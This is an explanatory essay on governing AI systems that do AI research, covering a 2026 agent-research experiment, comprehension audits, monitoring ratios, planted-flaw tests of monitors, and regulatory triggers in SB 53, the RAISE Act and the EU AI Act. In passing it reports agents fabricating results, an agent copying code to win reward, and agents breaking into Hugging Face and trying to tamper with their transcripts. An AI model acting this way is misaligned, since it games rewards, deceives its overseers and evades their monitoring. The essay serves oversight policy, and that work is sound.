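An experiment from the summer of 2026 shows how much having worked on a question can help someone judge research on it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished, human-written papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data fed into a model for tables has changed in character. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use for each question and a separate GPU budget. The researchers who had written the papers then graded the agents' results as conference reviewers would.

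The agents did all the engineering except for fixing one software bug, which the team had to patch. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. The team rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both agents started with sensible ideas, much like the authors' own first ideas, but gave up the ambitious ones after small tests on handpicked or artificial data. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other tried a few signals of changing data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed inside the model. The author grading it called this conclusion "a huge leap." Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

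The agents could also ask an AI reviewer for criticism. It never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts did later. But it listed the fatal problems alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Because both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognized a good one.

Two cases are enough to show that agents can handle the engineering and still fail at the research, but they give little evidence of how often this happens. Before the runs, 12 of the study's collaborators gave a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If each paper did have a 30% chance, both would still be rejected about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). When the team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the new agent failed in similar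 ways, which makes it less likely that the first setup caused the failures.

There are other reasons for caution. The graders had their own answers to the same questions and knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. Developers have since released stronger models.

The graders' experience matters as much for oversight as their grades do. They had spent months on these questions, so they could see that the agents had chosen the wrong experiments. A manager without that experience might have believed the agents' paper, which was long and careful and came with code to reproduce every result. If agents did all the research of this kind, few people would still have the experience to grade it.

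### An oral exam for researchers

The figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on automated research don't show whether their staff understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose to test this with "comprehension audits." Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as a new training method, and question the people responsible for it, as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. The session might last 90 minutes and be called at short notice. The researchers could use AI to find and display their files but not to answer questions. They would have to show what they understood when they approved the work, so studying it just before the audit should not help.

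The researcher who gave her agents a brief and received a ranking of forty ideas would have to explain how the agents had compared the ideas, how the winning method's code worked and why she had accepted the result. The standard covers only what the field as a whole understands, so she would not have to explain exactly why a neural network trained that way behaves as it does.

A team passes if at least one member can adequately answer every question about the design, the code and the process, and at least one shows good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. There is no numerical pass mark. A team with lesser gaps passes conditionally, with a deadline for fixing them. A team with even one critical gap fails. The company would then have to pause the release of any system that depends on the work, including internal releases, until the team had closed the gap. After repeated failures,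 the unit responsible would lose its authority to release anything.

Auditors could examine only a small sample of a company's research. If a quarter of the research would fail an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷). If only 5% would fail, the same chance would take 90 audits. Random auditing is therefore much better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at finding one dangerous flaw.

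The proposal appeared in October 2026, before anyone had tried an audit at an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits over about three months, with no binding consequences. It would take around 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. One test of the pilot would be whether two auditors, grading separately, agreed at least 90% of the time. If the audits found no gaps, that could mean that the staff understood their work well or that the audits were poor at finding gaps.

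A team can also understand research without judging it well. The proposed rules do not count errors of scientific judgment as failures, so a team that could explain every step of the two rejected papers might pass. The audits would help more with the problem Selsam describes, which is that people no longer look.

### Employees who can refuse

Leaders of an AI company who wanted to do something reckless would currently need many employees to cooperate, and any of them could refuse, object or tell outsiders. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that if automation left very few researchers, a handful of people could decide to develop and release dangerous capabilities with little to check them.

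If a reckless project needs 500 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. With only five people, it is about 5%. Real employees influence one another and may have money at stake, so these numbers probably overstate how much a large staff protects against such projects. But a small staff would provide less protection, and its members would be easier to choose for their loyalty.

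Researchers would also lose the ability to slow a project by refusing to work. If 50 of 500 researchers walk out, the project slows down, but if agents do the research, it can continue without them. Developers could train agents to refuse dangerous orders, but the leaders who give those orders might also control the training.

The best way to protect dissent depends on who sees the danger first. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, expects this to be the technical staff. She writes about a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches people at all mental work, but a company could adopt several of her proposals. She recommends a formal channel for dissent that must resolve complaints, not just record them, a representative who can speak for an employee anonymously, and a way for technical staff to trigger an emergency pause. These measures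 would do little in a laboratory with almost no technical staff.

This danger comes more from replacement than from assistance. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that a company's headcount could stay high or even grow as long as some of the work still needs people. The number of people able to object might therefore hardly change during years of assistance, then fall quickly once AI could do the last human tasks.

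### Flaws that reach the next model

Unlike a bug in ordinary software, a bug in AI research can spread beyond the code and change how a model behaves. For example, an agent might write a program to grade a new model's coding exercises and accidentally give full marks to code that skips the tests it would fail. The model would learn to skip those tests. If it later wrote the grading program for its own successor, it might make the same mistake, again without any person or AI intending harm.

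The first step of this has happened. The OpenAI agent that copied a software package it was supposed to recreate received a high reward because the scoring didn't detect the copying. Bodkin and colleagues warn that once a model has learned a flaw like this, the flaw may be impossible to detect, and removing it is expensive because the company has to retrain the model. They don't give an example of a flaw that passed from one generation of models to the next.

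Lermen describes another way a successor could be worse without sabotage. Researchers are already developing models that do some of their reasoning in numbers instead of words, and an agent told to make models more efficient might adopt such a design. The new model could work well, but people could no longer monitor it by reading its reasoning. A human researcher might make the same choice, but she could at least raise the problem with her colleagues, whereas an agent optimizing only for efficiency would have no reason to.

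### Can AI do the reviewing?

Lermen argues that oversight will get worse as research grows. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months. If the number of agents grows at the same rate, the ratio of what agents write to what people can read will rise from his estimate of 10,000 to about a million by September 2030. This projection assumes that the company never hires more readers, but it also leaves out gains in software efficiency, which would widen the gap further.

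People would depend on AI-written summaries that left out more every year. Lermen also expects people to check less carefully after the first few rounds went well, as they do with other automated systems, and to become more complacent after false alarms. The systems writing the summaries would themselves have to be trustworthy, and automated alignment research faces the same problem.

One option is to have AI do the reviewing, since it can review as fast as it writes. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents that had been given parts of the work made up or misrepresented results five times, and the agent coordinating them caught all five. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) describes trials at academic conferences in which 92.1% of participants found AI feedback on their papers helpful, and 35.4% of theory-paper authors discovered gaps that took more than an hour to fix.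 But those authors knew their own papers well enough to tell which criticisms were right.

In the example with 3,000 code changes a week, an AI reviewer that caught 90% of serious flaws before people saw the code would cut the number getting through from about 29 a week to about three, still about 15 times as many as before the agents were introduced. A second AI reviewer that also caught 90% and made unrelated mistakes would cut it to about 0.3 a week, close to the original rate. If the second reviewer missed the same flaws as the first, adding it would not reduce the number at all.

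AI reviewers seem to raise similar points to one another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were unlike any the human reviewers had raised, so adding one AI reviewer to a human panel could help a good deal. But two AI reviewers' points overlapped by 21%, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers, so an all-AI panel would offer less variety than its size suggests.

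AI review may also lead people to do less of the work themselves. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied software projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot as a code reviewer. Human contributors submitted more changes at first, but over time they submitted fewer and produced more code through automated accounts. If researchers at an AI company reacted the same way, AI review would catch more flaws now but leave fewer people able to notice its mistakes. To prevent that, the company could have its researchers regularly do some experiments and reviews themselves, even when the agents would be faster.

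## How rules treat AI that does AI research

A company that makes its researchers do work its agents could do faster may not keep doing so if its competitors don't. A law could bind all of them, but lawmakers would first have to decide what it applies to, which depends on whether they see research AI as a tool or as a replacement for researchers.

Toner and colleagues write that some observers see the use of AI in AI research as the start of the loop that Good described in the 1960s, while others see it as a change as ordinary as the move from paper to spreadsheets. A government that takes the spreadsheet view has no more reason to inspect an AI company's research than an engineering firm's calculations. It would regulate the products the company sells and the people who use them. A government that expects AI to take over the research has to look inside the company, because the danger could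 arise months before the company has anything to sell.

Most existing AI rules grew out of product law. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists the assumptions they inherited: development ends before use begins, harm comes from use outside the company, and legal duties start when a product reaches the market. None of these holds for a model that helps build its successor. The company uses the model while development continues, any harm could start inside the company, and the model may never go on sale. Companies also give internal models fewer safeguards and more power than released ones. Some use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and an internal research system may be able to launch training runs.

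### Four possible triggers

A rule needs a trigger, the event or measurement that brings its duties into force. For AI that does AI research, the trigger could be public release, internal deployment (the developer's own use of a model), the share of research that AI does, or a measured acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic in October 2026 is a good test case because people were still directing its research, but AI, including models it had not released, was speeding it up.

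| Trigger | Would it have applied to Anthropic in October 2026? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Not to the unreleased models | Misses everything that happens before release |
| Internal deployment | Yes | Also applies to a developer that uses its model only for small jobs |
| Share of research automated | Yes or no, depending on what counts as automated | Companies rate their own work |
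| Measured acceleration | Too close to call, if the threshold is a doubling | Takes months to measure |

Release is the easiest trigger to enforce because it is easy to establish whether a product is on sale, but it misses systems that a company uses only internally. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would have evaluators look for scheming and loss of control, but according to Kwon and Casper, the government could enforce its rules only against systems released outside the company.

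Some AI researchers expect public release to become a worse guide to which models companies have. Field and colleagues asked 25 researchers what companies would do with models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves and four expected public release. The most common reason given for keeping them private was that selling them would help competitors. The next was that computing power used to serve customers can't also be used for research.

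Internal deployment is a much better trigger for catching the danger early, but it doesn't show much about how far a company has gone toward replacing its researchers. It would treat a company whose staff use a model to find bugs the same as one whose agents run every experiment. Deciding when to repeat an assessment is also a problem. Kwon and Casper point out that companies can retrain and reconnect internal models continuously, because no customer depends on a stable version. A model that passed an assessment in January may be very different by March, even if no one has announced a new one.

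The share of research done by AI depends heavily on the definition, even though it seems to measure replacement directly. In August, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research work. If the count includes work in which AI does large pieces under close human direction, the share is above 90%. A law that applied once AI did half of the research would therefore have covered Anthropic only under the looser definition. A company near the limit could also move some projects into a lower category by adding a human sign-off, without anyone understanding the work better.

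A trigger based on acceleration would cover research that people still direct but that moves much faster than before, which the other definitions of replacement miss. But acceleration is hard to prove. METR estimated that Anthropic was moving at 1.9 times its old pace, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Treating that as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true figure was above two. A rule triggered at two would therefore have applied if Anthropic had to prove that it had not passed the threshold, but not if a regulator had to prove that it had. Lawmakers would have to decide who carries the burden of proof, and the same choice affects Anthropic's own threshold.

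These triggers could work in sequence. Internal deployment could start a duty to report, and evidence of acceleration, or of AI taking over decisions, could bring in stricter duties. Chan, Winter and colleagues similarly suggest reserving the strongest reporting and auditing requirements for companies whose systems lead at AI research or pass some threshold of ability at it, though they don't specify the threshold.

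### What the laws require

California's SB 53, enacted on September 29, 2025, and in effect since January 1, 2026, combines two of the triggers. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so a company must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model. The law has separate duties for internal use, which apply to "large frontier developers," companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

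Such a company must publish and follow a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally" and the risk that a model will get around oversight. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

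These duties would have applied to Anthropic's unreleased models, but they would have given California little information about the speed of the company's research. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A doubling in the pace of research doesn't meet this definition, although it could make all of these incidents more likely. The law also doesn't require developers to report how much of their research AI does. The share of work that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, a period that only two quarterly summaries would cover.

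The revenue limit creates another gap. A new company that built self-improving AI but sold nothing would not have to assess its internal use of the model, however capable the model was.

SB 53 also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. One such incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The behavior of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their transcripts might qualify, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. It is debatable whether the attack raised the risk of a catastrophe enough to meet the definition.

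California's legislators weakened the bill's internal-use provisions before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the changes let developers give the state confidential summaries of their assessments of internal models instead of publishing the assessments, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. By October 2026, OpenAI's heaviest users of agents were each using more than $23,000 worth of computing a day, so one such researcher's computing would equal the maximum penalty in about six weeks.

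New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. The January 2026 version, since amended, covered internal use and required quarterly summaries, but Kwon and Casper found that it left "extensively" undefined, as California's law does. It gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and required them to register with the state. It lacked California's protections for employees who report dangers. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

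Europe's position is less clear. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, a few weeks after the EU published a code of practice that companies can sign to show how they comply. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) finds that the act never plainly states whether it covers models that companies use internally. The act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use, which suggests that it covers these models. But it exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development, and arguably also research and testing before internal deployment.

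This exemption might give developers a better argument for staying outside the law the closer their systems come to purely replacing researchers. A model that runs experiments but also writes product code and answers customers is plainly not for research alone, while one built only for AI research and never meant for sale has a stronger claim to the exemption. A court could reject that claim on the ground that commercial AI development is not the "scientific" research the exemption was written for.

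Under the code of practice, companies owe detailed reports on a model when they place it on the market. For an internal model, Kwon and Casper write, the main document is a general safety framework, and the company decides for itself when the model has changed enough to need another assessment. Bodkin and colleagues note that the act requires people who oversee "high-risk" systems to be able to understand what those systems can and can't do. But the high-risk list covers uses such as hiring and credit, not AI research, and the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

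### What companies could report

None of these laws would let a government see how close a company is to replacing its researchers. Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organization RAND in October 2026, looked for policies that would make sense whether AI research speeds up a little or a lot. Gathering better information is an obvious candidate because it is useful in either case. They found gaps in what companies report, including how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, and found gaps in chipmakers' reporting too.

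Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to consider making such reports mandatory and standard across companies. The reports would include how a company divides its research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI workers. Outsiders could use those figures to estimate *r*, the returns to research effort. Companies would also report how they decide to use research agents more widely, where agents influence high-stakes decisions, and what has gone wrong.

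Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the testing organization Apollo Research, that counts of AI's work are no longer much help. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges, so that share can hardly rise further. They divide the transfer of research to AI into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions, and they want companies to report on the last two.

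People already review only a tiny share of AI agents' work at Anthropic. On the company's most-used internal platform, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people read about 50. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people read about one in every one to two million. This is less alarming if the rest are harmless apart from a few exceptions that the monitors reliably find. But Anthropic has not tested its human reviewers extensively, so outsiders cannot tell whether that is the case.

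They propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their displays. Apollo already runs such tests on AI companies' monitors, so it has a stake in the idea. The idea is still good, because a company can't improve its score just by hiring reviewers who approve everything.

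They also want companies to report how long people take to stop a problem. In one incident, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A faster monitor would have saved very little time. If a large incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 a week, they would need almost two years to read them all, though a company would presumably bring in more people.

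The measures for decisions come closest to separating assistance from replacement. A company would list the decisions that only people may make, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. It would add deliberately flawed AI proposals to those its managers review, and report how many they rejected. It would also report any reserved decision that an agent made itself. A company that automated all its coding could do better on these measures than one that automated much less but whose managers approved whatever the agents proposed.

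The report sometimes overstates how far automation has progressed. Its summary presents Claude's 26% as evidence that companies are handing over decisions about safety and release, but its later discussion finds that people still make those decisions. It also claims that companies expect to remove people from the process entirely by 2027 or 2028, but OpenAI's stated goal for 2028 is an AI researcher that works under human supervision.

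### Evaluators inside the company

Reports are only as reliable as the companies that write them, so several proposals would place outsiders inside the companies. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments could require independent evaluation of a model before a company uses it internally, or could place auditors within certain companies. They compare this to the oversight of nuclear power and banking in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants, and Kwon and Casper note that these inspectors can see monitoring data as it comes in.

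METR's eleven weeks of work on Anthropic's research were a voluntary trial of something similar. METR could use test scores from unreleased models, but Anthropic redacted most of the decisive evidence. Pistillo and colleagues add that METR had planned to verify how much computing power the company devoted to safety, but this check was dropped partway through the project. They conclude that voluntary arrangements probably won't be enough in the long run.

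Under a legal right of access, the company would no longer choose what the evaluators could examine. The evaluators could still give confidential details to the government alone, which would meet Anthropic's objection that publishing them would help its rivals. They could also run the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose. But access doesn't include the power to stop anything, so a law would also have to specify who acts on a bad report. Two federal bills would grant that power in an emergency, the FRONTIER Act to the secretary of commerce and the AI Kill Switch Act to the secretary of homeland security.

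### Limits on speed or on kinds of AI

Some proposals would limit the research itself, not just collect information about it. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open statement, "Pacing the Frontier." *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports 1,224 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers warned that their companies "could be close to automating AI research" and asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement.

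The statement is a call for the ability to slow down rather than for a slowdown, which helps explain how companies racing to automate research could sign it. They give up nothing until the tools exist and somebody decides to use them. Even so, the danger is hard to dismiss as an outsider's fantasy when so many of the people doing the work have signed.

Chan, Winter and colleagues describe what such tools might be. A government could make further development conditional on safety measures, or limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. It could work with data centers on ways to pause particular research jobs, and require companies to run some systems on networks with no outside connection. A pause would also have to cover a company's other research. Otherwise staff could move the computing power to other projects, as OpenAI's staff did with most of the computing power they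 could no longer use for Astra.

A limit on how fast AI capabilities may advance would apply equally whether people or AI agents did the research. A company could therefore replace all its researchers with agents and still comply if it stayed within the limit.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre instead proposes limiting the kind of AI that is allowed. He would permit tool AI and bar systems that are autonomous, general and highly capable all at once. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins could be superhuman because it does only one thing, and a self-driving car could act by itself because it can only drive. A general adviser could be allowed if it left the actions to people. Since the danger lies in the system and not in its sale, the ban would have to cover models that a company never releases.

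Aguirre's rule does not separate AI that assists researchers from AI that replaces them. Drexler's collection of narrow services could, in principle, replace researchers even if no single service had all three properties. A general agent that works for days at a time might be forbidden even if a scientist chose its task and checked its results. The rule is worth considering because it would prevent the systems most likely to pursue their own goals, but it would not by itself keep people in research.

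It would also be hard to apply. All three properties come in degrees, and a short program can turn an adviser into an agent by carrying out its advice. A government would have to control what people attach to a permitted model as well as the model itself.

In 2024, an international group of scientists proposed a simpler limit. Their statement, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, would rule out AI that can copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help. Anthropic could probably claim to meet that standard in October 2026, since people directed the research and approved the results. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval means nothing unless the people giving it understand what they approve. On that reading, Anthropic would also have to show that those people understood the results.

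### The case against limits

Field and colleagues asked 25 researchers about "red lines," limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. The researchers were divided, and even supporters of red lines saw problems with them. Almost all favored some form of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds, often without being asked to compare the two.

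The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before the acceleration at Anthropic and the attack on Hugging Face. Bodkin and colleagues read one chart as showing that 14 of the 25 researchers considered automated AI research a serious or primary risk, but according to the survey's own summary, 20 named it among the most severe and urgent risks. The team used Claude to sort the researchers' positions for its charts, which may explain some of the confusion about the results.

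One of the main problems was how to define red lines. A forecasting researcher pointed out that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger people worry about. A government can easily check whether a model passes a test, but the test may have little to do with runaway progress. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better, but nobody knows how to measure it, and one researcher noted that even a compiler that improves its own code might count. A former employee of a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy." A crude rule will sometimes be wrong, but everyone can see what the rule is and whether someone has broken it.

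Researchers also doubted that anyone could verify compliance with controls on AI that does AI research, and some thought enforcement would take an unjustifiable amount of surveillance. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who favor preparing such controls, warn that a government could use badly designed ones to slow every company except its favorite. Requiring reports to several bodies, or using auditors the government doesn't appoint, would make that harder but not impossible.

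Competition makes any limit a greater burden for those who obey it. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for people. Without that waiting, each session could finish its work up to five times as fast. The company would gain much less, because a researcher can turn to one agent while another waits. Still, a law requiring more human approval would add to the waiting, and a company in another country might not have to follow it. Companies also expect an early lead in self-improving AI to grow, so a company that falls behind might never catch up.

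This is a strong argument against one country acting alone for long, but a weaker one against an agreement that everyone can verify. Methods for verifying that a developer abroad has stopped a training run are still undeveloped, and Field recommends that the US government fund research on verification. In the meantime, Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that countries share information about incidents, agree to report early warning signs, and practice their responses in war games.

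Delay can also do harm when there are no rivals. According to the same paper, an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, so a slower pace would harm people who are ill now. How much weight this deserves depends partly on what the delay achieves. A month spent testing whether a new model sabotages its successors is easier to defend than a month spent waiting for an official to review paperwork.

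One researcher at a leading company told Field and colleagues that any threshold set now might look silly later, because AI could pass it without much happening. For example, a red line set in 2025 at the point where AI writes most of a company's code would have stopped Anthropic in 2026, while people were still directing its research. But Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed since October 2025, so a warning when AI began writing most of its code would not have been foolish.

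Another researcher said that a red line set too early could block useful work, while one set too late would be no use when people needed it. Chan, Winter and colleagues propose that governments write measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, because normal lawmaking would be too slow once an intelligence explosion had begun. Governments would need access to that evidence, and under present laws the companies hold most of it.
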